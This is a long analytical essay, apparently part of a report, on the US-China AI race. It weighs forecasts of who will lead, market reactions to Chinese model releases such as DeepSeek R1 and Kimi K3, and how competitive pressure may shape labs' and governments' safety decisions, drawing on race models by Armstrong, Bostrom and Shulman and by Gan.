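Being first would probably be worth less to a Chinese firm than to an American one, because a US firm that arrived a few months later could soon run far more AI systems as researchers and might overtake it. The Chinese firm could avoid this disadvantage only if its system needed much less compute, or if it had found a use for its lead that took just a few months.

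## Who forecasts the winner, and how can such a forecast be checked?

Executives, researchers and analysts often predict who will win the AI race. Few give a probability or a deadline, and most don't explain what they mean by winning. The best-known predictions are about which country will have the best models or the leading company, so they can come true without settling which country will build human-level AI first.

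### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang cited Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's easier access to energy. He later said that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

Huang's second remark softened the first without contradicting it, because a country can be slightly behind now and win later. He gave no date and didn't define winning. Ten months later, just after OpenAI released Astra, he declared that AGI had arrived. If he meant that China would reach AGI first, his prediction was wrong by his own later account.

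Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind. He added that Chinese firms had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. His estimate of the current gap fits the measured lag, but it isn't a forecast of who will lead.

The most specific forecasts came from the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years, or between January 2029 and January 2031. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao Shunyu of Tencent called the probability "actually quite high". Lin Junyang of Alibaba talked about obstacles until Li pressed him for a number, then said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". The other two panellists, Tang Jie of Z.ai and the computer scientist Yang Qiang,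 gave no probability.

Yao's answer depended on China solving its problems with lithography and chip software, selling more AI to businesses, and finding more people willing to take risks. He didn't say whether "quite high" already allowed for the chance that some of this wouldn't happen. For example, someone who gives China an 80% chance if it solves these problems, a 10% chance if it doesn't, and even odds of solving them should put the overall chance at 45%.

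Press coverage changed both answers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives Lin's odds of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic as "less than 20 percent". The new number is a fair reading of "very optimistic", but the event is different, since a Chinese company could pass Anthropic while Google stayed ahead of both. The article also reports that Yao considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up. In the translation, he was answering a question about leading, and the moderator supplied the timeframe. The translation may also be inexact, because it is a shortened English version of a transcript published by a Chinese technology influencer.

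Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the first, the US government has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario.

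The introduction makes the second scenario sound more alarming than the full description does. It describes Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but the full description leaves them slightly behind. Chinese models were already about six or seven months behind when the paper came out, so the second scenario is not very different from the present. Anthropic also leaves out two possibilities. A Chinese firm might catch up through better methods despite tight controls, or US firms might pull further ahead despite loose controls because they spend much more.

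The 12-to-24-month lead looks high compared with Anthropic's own figures on compute. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, an 11-fold gap corresponds to a lag of just under 11 months in the simple model that converts compute gaps into lags. A 12-month lead would require a 15-fold gap, and a 24-month lead a 225-fold gap. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which could widen the gap. But if the leader moves faster, each month of lead also requires a larger gap, so a two-year lead becomes harder to reach. On these assumptions, the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible, but the upper end would require advantages besides chips.

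Forecasts with more careful definitions usually address a different question. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when human-level AI will arrive, not where. People on the betting site Polymarket have bet on which company will top Arena's ranking at the end of a particular month. Those bets are easy to settle, but they cover only the near future, and the ranking reflects only which answers voters prefer.

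### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of these speakers would benefit if people believed them.

| Speaker's position | Claim that would help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | China will win despite export controls | The controls look pointless |
| US laboratory that wants tighter controls | China is close, but only because of American chips and models | The controls look urgent and effective |
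| US laboratory that wants lighter rules or public money | China is about to overtake | Delay looks dangerous |
| Chinese firm that wants state support | China is behind because it lacks chips and money | Support looks necessary |
| Chinese firm that is raising money | China will soon catch up | The shares look cheap |
| Investor in US AI firms | The US will lose its lead unless it spends more | More money goes to the investor's companies |

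Huang fits the first row because he listed export restrictions, which cost Nvidia sales, among the reasons China would win. Anthropic fits the second because it competes with Chinese firms and used its paper to ask for stricter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. The paper came out while Donald Trump was visiting China, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing "no coincidence".

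Chinese executives' biases are harder to identify because they have reasons to exaggerate in both directions. Tang warned that the gap with the US "might still be widening" just after his company and MiniMax had together raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong. His new shareholders would probably have preferred better news, but a gloomy forecast might have helped him with the government, so a critic could find a motive for almost any forecast he made.

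Anthropic makes this kind of argument itself when it writes that the main Chinese voices calling export controls futile are officials and state media, who are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Anthropic was trying to influence them too. If that motive were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss both sides' claims, and we still wouldn't know whether the controls work.

Forecasters' beliefs can also shape their interests. Some people at Anthropic may want export controls because they expect a close race, not the other way round. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies with something to gain, so ignoring them all would discard much of the best evidence.

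It's more useful to separate the parts of a claim that others can check. Huang is right that China has plenty of electricity, but this doesn't show that China will win, because its firms are short of chips to use it. Qian calls this kind of reasoning mistaking resources for useful capabilities. Anthropic has an interest in claiming that a lack of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, but Lin said much the same while working for a rival. Anthropic's claim that tighter controls could produce a US lead of up to two years has much less support.

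ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a different criticism, that Anthropic holds its views on China like religious doctrine and won't consider evidence against them. If so, the problem is overconfidence, and looking for a financial motive wouldn't reveal it. A better test is whether Anthropic will accept that something could prove it wrong. The US government restricted overseas chip rentals in November 2026, and Anthropic says distillers are collecting far less data, so some of the conditions for its first scenario are starting to be met. If both changes last and Chinese models are still six months behind in 2028, Anthropic's forecast will have failed. The company could reply that smuggling or distillation had continued, so agreeing now on how to measure them would help.

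### Checking a headline

On 28 October 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), a headline that translates as "China's large AI models will lead the world in 2030". The article describes a forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence, the research firm that also tracks the gap on LiveBench.

The article's first sentence is more cautious than its headline. The headline has "will", but the sentence uses *youwang*, which means something like "is well placed to". An account in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030*, likewise describes China as being in a position to lead.

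Further down, both articles report that American models will probably keep a slim lead at the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think China is well placed to supply cheap AI because it is skilled at optimising software, and that it may do better than the US at spreading it. They expect the two countries to share leadership in AI. They do not predict that China will overtake the US at the frontier, though someone who read only the headline would probably think they do.

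The analysts expect China to lead in eight of 17 industries, including large language models. Their forecast has a clear deadline, the end of 2030, but neither article explains how they decide who leads an industry. China is already ahead in downloads from Hugging Face, while the US has been ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at every date since 2023. Earlier the same month, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap on LiveBench at 3%. The choice of measure could therefore decide whether the forecast comes true.

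To check the headline's stronger claim, we have to rewrite it as something that can turn out false, such as "At the end of 2030, a Chinese firm's model will have the highest score on the ECI." We can then split the forecast by whether Chinese firms get enough chips:

chance of leading = (chance of enough chips × chance of leading with them) + (chance of too few chips × chance of leading anyway)

Suppose "enough" means at least a third of the compute of the leading US firms. Bloomberg Intelligence expects China to narrow the gap in semiconductors without becoming fully self-sufficient, so 30% may be a reasonable guess for that. If the chance of leading is 40% with enough chips and 8% without them, the total is about 18%:

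(30% × 40%) + (70% × 8%) ≈ 18%

These numbers are guesses, but they make it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who expects Chinese chipmakers to do well might double the first number to 60%, which raises the total to 27%. Someone who believes Chinese firms are more creative might raise the chance that they lead despite having too few chips from 8% to 25%, which raises the total to about 30%. Neither change on its own brings the chance close to half. Someone would have to be optimistic about both chips and methods to justify the "will" in the headline.

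Even then, a Chinese firm that leads in 2030 will have come second if a US firm has already built human-level AI.

We should also decide in advance what would prove the forecast wrong. The rewritten version fails if a US model has the highest ECI score on 31 December 2030. Since scores are uncertain by a few points, we should call the result a tie if the best two models are too close to separate. At the end of 2028, the forecast will look much less likely if Chinese models are more than a year behind US models, and much more likely if they are within two months of them.

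The weaker forecast, that China will lead in cheap AI, needs a separate test, such as whether Chinese models handle more than half of AI use outside China and the US. That lead might not make much money. According to Al Bayan, the analysts expect Chinese AI companies to keep cutting prices and remain unprofitable until they set prices more rationally.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Air Street Press (2025), which publishes the annual State of AI Report, predicted that a Chinese lab would top "a global leaderboard" within a year. The report's lead author, Nathan Benaich, invests in AI companies.

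The publisher's page on the prediction, the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, sets a stricter test than that wording. A Chinese model has to come first on a major ranking of broad ability and stay there through routine updates. Kimi K3 arguably met the original wording in July 2026, when it beat the leading US models in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, but that category is too narrow for the stricter test. When the page was last updated, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five, but none had taken and held first place.

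*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that by 8 October 2026 Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google led Arena. It describes the frontier as a race between three American laboratories. The prediction seems to have failed the stricter test.

Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the lead in performance rankings has passed back and forth between the US and China several times since early 2025, so a reader might think the forecast had come true before anyone made it. The report can be consistent with the State of AI page if it counts brief or narrow leads. But the Arena ratings it gives for March 2026 show four US companies ahead, with between 1,481 and 1,503 points, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek.

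State of AI had more success with an earlier prediction that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Benaich counts DeepSeek's R1 as having done so. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat o1 by less than one point on each of three tests, two in mathematics and one in programming, and o1 scored higher on others. The prediction also wasn't specific to Chinese models.

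Since 2018, the State of AI Report has graded 59 of its predictions, marking 31 as right, eight as partly right and 20 as wrong. Its success rate is 53% if only the fully right ones count. It's hard to tell how good this is because the predictions come without probabilities, and getting half right would be impressive for long shots but poor for safe bets. The publisher also does its own grading, though it deserves credit for listing its failures.

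Some forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated China. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be better than the US by 2025. He was drawing on the timetable in China's national plan. But US models led the ECI throughout 2025. In May 2024, Schmidt said the US was two or three years ahead, partly because China was short of chips. In Epoch AI's data, the lag that month was 14 months, the longest since 2023. By December, Schmidt was saying that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

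In 2017 Schmidt mistakenly treated a government's goal as a forecast. In 2024 he overestimated how much the chip controls had slowed Chinese firms, or at least how soon the effect would show. The controls were then less than two years old, and Chinese firms still had the Nvidia chips they had bought before the rules covered them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more careful prediction about chips in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If export controls kept China from getting that many chips, he expected only the US and its allies to have such AI, at least for a while. His dates run to the end of 2027, so it's too early to judge the prediction. Chinese firms have trailed US firms by a few months since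 then, but that doesn't refute it, because it was about a time when training would require far more chips than it did in early 2025.

Lin's forecast will be easier to grade. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the result:

score = (probability − result)²

The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a Chinese company is the most advanced in the world at the deadline, Lin's 20% will score 0.64. If not, it will score 0.04. Yao's "quite high" can't be scored without a number. If he meant 70%, he would score 0.09 if a Chinese company leads and 0.49 if it doesn't.

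A better score on one result won't show which of them is the better forecaster. Lin's 20% estimate could be exactly right even if a Chinese company takes the lead, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

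## How does the belief in a race affect investment?

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect. In January 2025 and July 2026, Chinese firms released models that seemed to change those expectations within days. Both times, investors seem to have treated Chinese progress mainly as a threat to profits rather than as a reason for US firms to buy more chips. US firms still kept increasing their spending, but no public evidence shows how much of the increase came from rivalry with China rather than from customer demand or competition among US firms.

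### Nvidia's record loss

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reports that the company lost $593 billion of market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* (Tom's Hardware) gives a slightly lower figure.

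DeepSeek seemed to have come close to the best US models with far less compute. If other firms could do the same, they would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations, so shares in the companies that supply these fell. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, lost 30% and the electricity company Vistra lost 28%. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, rose 1.9%.

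Marcus had warned the day before that Nvidia could soon take a serious hit. He compared the company to a shovel seller in a gold rush who might find that people needed far fewer shovels. Nvidia took the hit immediately, but demand for its chips did not fall.

The timing suggests that investors were reacting to publicity as well as new facts. DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December, but share prices moved only after R1 had been out for several days and DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

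### What the $6 million paid for

The widely quoted cost of about $6 million was for V3, the model underlying R1. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million of this. Training the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000. Turning V3 into R1 required more reinforcement learning, which Taboga says cost about $294,000, citing a later peer-reviewed account.

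The number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on that much text would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. But the estimate depends on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text, which outsiders can't check.

DeepSeek stated that its reported training cost left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, though he couldn't confirm them. If the reports were right, the training run used about 4% of the company's chips.

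People who compared $6 million with the billions that US firms spend were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of running a whole company. Comparing single runs is fairer. Stanford's AI Index estimated compute costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

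V3 was still much cheaper than any of these, but Amodei argued the saving was unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out months after the US models it resembled and was, in his view, somewhat weaker, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. He had a reason to play down a competitor's achievement, but he accepted DeepSeek's figure and praised its engineering.

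### Did cheaper AI reduce the demand for chips?

The demand for chips depends on two things:

chips needed = amount of AI work × chips per unit of work

In January 2025, investors worried that more efficient AI methods would reduce demand for chips. But if a new method cuts the chips needed for each task by 90%, total demand for chips still rises if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

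Amodei expected more demand for a different reason. If a new method halves the cost of training a model, the developer can spend the same money on a smarter one. He thought smarter models were so valuable that firms would do this every time, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

As demand rose, Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026 and $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The four biggest US spenders planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026.

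People also used far more AI. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many firms' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's closed models fell from 64% to 23%, but their use grew nearly 40-fold.

These figures refute the prediction that firms would soon need fewer chips, but they don't show that DeepSeek caused the increase. Chip sales were already growing quickly before R1, and reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task. Some of the growth on OpenRouter may have come from developers who had previously bought AI elsewhere.

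### The reaction to Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the main US share indices fell by almost exactly as much as they had after R1, but the heaviest losses were at different companies. Taboga gives these changes in price:

| Shares | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
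| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips, whereas Kimi K3 gave them little reason to. Kimi K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a lot of tokens. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost only 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and more than three times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

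So investors had mainly learned of one more supplier of near-frontier models. That was bad news for Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have few other businesses. Alibaba can also make money from shopping and cloud services, and its shares barely moved. On this reading, a Chinese success hurt other Chinese developers more than it hurt American ones.

Other events make the comparison unreliable, and Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the price changes. Chip shares had been falling since late June 2026, and US attacks in Iran had pushed up oil prices. Alphabet dropped 4% on 16 July after reports that it was delaying a flagship AI model, according to *Nasdaq drops 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough rattles tech stocks* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026).

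Estimates for private companies are even less reliable. An analyst quoted in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic had lost $314 billion in estimated value. But futures linked to the two companies, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by only 5% and 1.8%. A 5% fall would equal $314 billion only if the companies had together been worth over $6 trillion.

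The argument about chip demand soon returned. NDTV reports that less than two days after the launch, Moonshot was running out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. Several analysts quoted in *Aktien von NVIDIA, Micron & Co* concluded that cheaper Chinese models would increase demand for chips, especially memory chips.

### How much US spending is about China?

Nvidia's shares fell both times, so hope of a spending race wasn't enough to support the price. If US firms spent mainly to stay ahead of China, a stronger Chinese rival should make them buy more chips, and the shares should rise. Investors may have misjudged the effect, as they did in 2025, or they may have expected Chinese competition to leave US firms with less money to spend.

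US firms explain their spending differently to investors and to officials. They mostly tell investors about customers. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon said most of its spending on technology infrastructure was to support the growth of its cloud business. The same year, Microsoft told shareholders it expected capital spending to rise to support its cloud services and AI investments.

OpenAI talks more about China when it wants something from the government. In March 2025, it told the White House's science office that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In October, it told the same office that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Its requests included extending a tax credit for chip factories, worth 35% of qualifying spending, to AI data centres.

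On 21 January 2025, the backers of Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI, announced that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. They said the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and create hundreds of thousands of jobs, but they didn't mention China by name. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released its R1 model only the day before, so R1 can't have been the reason for a plan of that size. A more general fear of China could have been one of the reasons.

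These differences don't mean that the firms were misleading anyone, because investors want to know who will pay for the data centres, while officials want to know what the country will gain. But neither kind of statement shows how much a firm would have spent without Chinese rivals.

The US AI industry would probably have spent a great deal even if China had no AI industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and each would still fear falling behind the other two. Demand is also spreading beyond the largest cloud companies. Nvidia's sales to smaller AI cloud providers, industrial firms and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Many of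 the smaller buyers probably have no plans to build human-level AI, although some rent their chips to firms that do.

Belief in a race may have more influence through government. If officials offer tax credits or faster permits because they fear China, US firms can build more, whatever their own motives. Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was an early appeal to this fear. But nobody has shown how much extra investment such appeals have produced.

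The US restrictions of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese firms may provide a better test. If Chinese models fall well behind and US firms keep increasing their spending, rivalry with China is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. If US spending slows instead, the cause will be harder to identify, because customers might have bought less or lenders might have lent less at the same time.

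### Why Chinese firms struggle to make money

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, raising about $560 million and $620 million. Neither was close to making a profit. Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan, according to its prospectus.

Investors in Chinese AI are also paying for results they expect far in the future. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, or about 100 times that revenue, for its own Hong Kong listing.

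Competition makes it hard for Chinese AI firms to profit. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, according to Mint. China has more than 1,100 language models, and their developers are in a price war over tokens. ByteDance makes money from its Doubao app, but the DeepSeek and Tencent chatbots are free. Lea says the industry needs fewer firms and more stable prices.

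Chinese customers also pay less. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) reports that China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's, partly because Chinese companies often build their own tools. Lower wages also make AI worth less to employers. A tool that saves a tenth of an engineer's time is worth $5,700 a year to a company that pays the engineer $57,000, roughly the average for an AI engineer in China, and $15,000 to a company that pays $150,000.

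Government support makes up for some of this. Chinese firms can get money from state-guided funds, use public computing centres and apply for vouchers that cut their bills for compute and data. Ngai and Leung add that data centres get discounted land and, in some provinces, half-price electricity. This support helps firms survive without profits, but it may also prolong the price war by keeping weak competitors in business. Taboga warns against attributing DeepSeek's low costs to subsidies alone, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices, and nobody has enough information to separate these effects.

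The price war is a serious handicap for a firm that wants to build human-level AI. Selling tokens cheaply brings in users but leaves little money for chips and experiments.

### Is human-level AI a sales pitch?

Some critics think the promise of human-level AI exists largely to attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but deep hype can last much longer because nobody can check promises about a vague and distant future. The vagueness also helps companies raise money, since different investors can imagine different uses for the same technology. Talk of a race could add to the pressure to invest by making investors afraid of missing the winner.

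Belsunces Gonçalves bases this theoretical argument on statements and documents from people in the industry, and doesn't test whether firms that promise human-level AI raise more money than similar firms that don't. Some of the promises are also easier to check than the argument suggests. For example, it will soon be possible to check Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027.

The main reply is that spending follows revenue. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost around six times as much as open ones. Developers wouldn't pay that much for what AI might do in the future if a cheaper model would do the job. They were paying for models they found useful at the time, though part of the value may have been reliability or the convenience of not switching.

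Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence for this reply, because they would be just as high if AI firms were buying chips with investors' money and never earned it back. Nvidia is also betting on future demand. By October 2026, it had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

Firms have to build data centres before they can earn anything from them, so even cautious spending depends on a forecast. Demand from existing customers can explain why firms are expanding, while hopes for human-level AI may explain why investors tolerate such large losses. The two explanations will be easier to separate if revenue stops growing while human-level AI still seems years away. If investors keep funding bigger data centres then, it will be because they hope for human-level AI.

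## How does the belief in a race affect safety decisions?

Safety testing takes time and chips that an AI laboratory could use for its next model, so managers who think a rival is close behind have a reason to test less. US officials and executives have cited competition, often with China, when they rejected safety rules or loosened safety promises. But most of them also had other reasons, and much of the pressure to hurry comes from other American firms.

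### How a race squeezes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this pressure with a few simple assumptions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

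Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can accept defeat, or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D:

value of accepting defeat = s × (1 − e)

value of winning = s − D

The follower accepts defeat if that is worth at least as much as winning, which happens when s is no more than D / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses exactly that level:

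leader's safety = D / e, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is 0.5 instead, the leader can choose complete safety.

The leading firm chooses its safety level based on the lead it thinks it has. If its true lead is 0.5 but its managers believe it is 0.1, they choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster, even though they could have won with a safety level of 1. Exaggerating how close China is could cause this kind of harm.

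The opposite mistake can make disaster less likely. If the lead is really 0.1 but the leader thinks it is 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.9, so the chance of disaster is about 10% instead of 80%. Even the leader is better off despite losing, because its rival's likely success is worth about 0.45 to it, while winning at a safety level of 0.2 is worth only 0.2. This lasts only until the leader notices what the follower has done. The leader then reduces its own safety to get back in front, the follower responds in the same way, and both keep cutting until the leader is back at 0.2.

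Information can therefore be dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so publishing rankings of US and Chinese models could make the race more dangerous. But they note that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another and reach an agreement.

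The model leaves out a lot. We can't put a lag of seven months into the formula, because D is the amount of safety the follower must give up to draw level, and nobody has measured that. In the model, the follower learns nothing from the leader's work, whereas Chinese firms learn a lot from American AI models. The model's teams also choose only once, and they can't sign an agreement or inspect each other. Safety always slows a team down in the model, but a real laboratory may lose customers if its AI is unreliable.

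### The race doesn't need two countries

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories, which could all be American, as AI advances from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, laboratories that race complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

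The numbers are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also leave out how severe the common rule would be. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22, because the laboratories keep installing more chips. Under Gan's formula, lengthening it to 69 months would require them to nearly halt that research, cutting its share of compute from 50% to about 0.06%.

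If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down by less, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan also finds that the laboratories would all slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Chinese firms' open releases are closer to immediate publication than American firms' secrecy is, but they come after a delay, and the firms may keep some research private.

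*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that rivals race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. If a team would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival deployed an unsafe system, that harm gives it no reason to let the rival go first. The conclusion is much weaker if a team's own caution makes a catastrophe less likely, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

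### Decisions that cite competition

When politicians say they made a decision because of China, we learn how they justify it, but not whether China caused it. To show that, we would need evidence that they would have decided differently without a Chinese rival.

The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the plan tells agencies to remove rules that hinder AI. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But President Donald Trump would probably have deregulated AI even without a belief in a race. A year before the plan, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Joe Biden's main order on AI because, it said, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That promise didn't mention China. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek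 released R1, and later that month told agencies to remove ten existing regulations, on any subject, for each new one. The plan also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so it doesn't treat all safety work as an obstacle.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Against racing to AGI* adds that OpenAI has used the race to argue against rules on copyrighted training material. OpenAI would save money without such rules even if China were not competing.

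Warnings about losing the race to China don't always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban.

Abiri also argues that AI leads disappear too quickly to justify deregulating to gain one. He cites the gap between US and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but a lead of only months still supports his point that deregulation is unlikely to produce a lasting advantage. However, even a short lead might be decisive when human-level AI arrives.

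Anthropic explicitly linked its safety policy to competition when it changed the policy in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can take only the safety precautions its lead allows.

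But the competitor could also be another US firm. Chinese models are several months behind, while OpenAI and Google are close enough to Anthropic to take first place from it on some rankings. The new condition could therefore free Anthropic from having to pause even if China had no AI industry.

Trump's refusal to slow down AI development in September 2026 is the most direct case. Before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

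Trump's stated reason was to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues report that he had also insisted that month that "We are leading China, and all others". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader confident of its lead becomes more careful. Trump used the US lead as a reason not to be more careful, which suggests that fear of losing it doesn't fully explain his position. Earlier in September, he had also rejected domestic AI rules, saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

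### Laboratories that paused anyway

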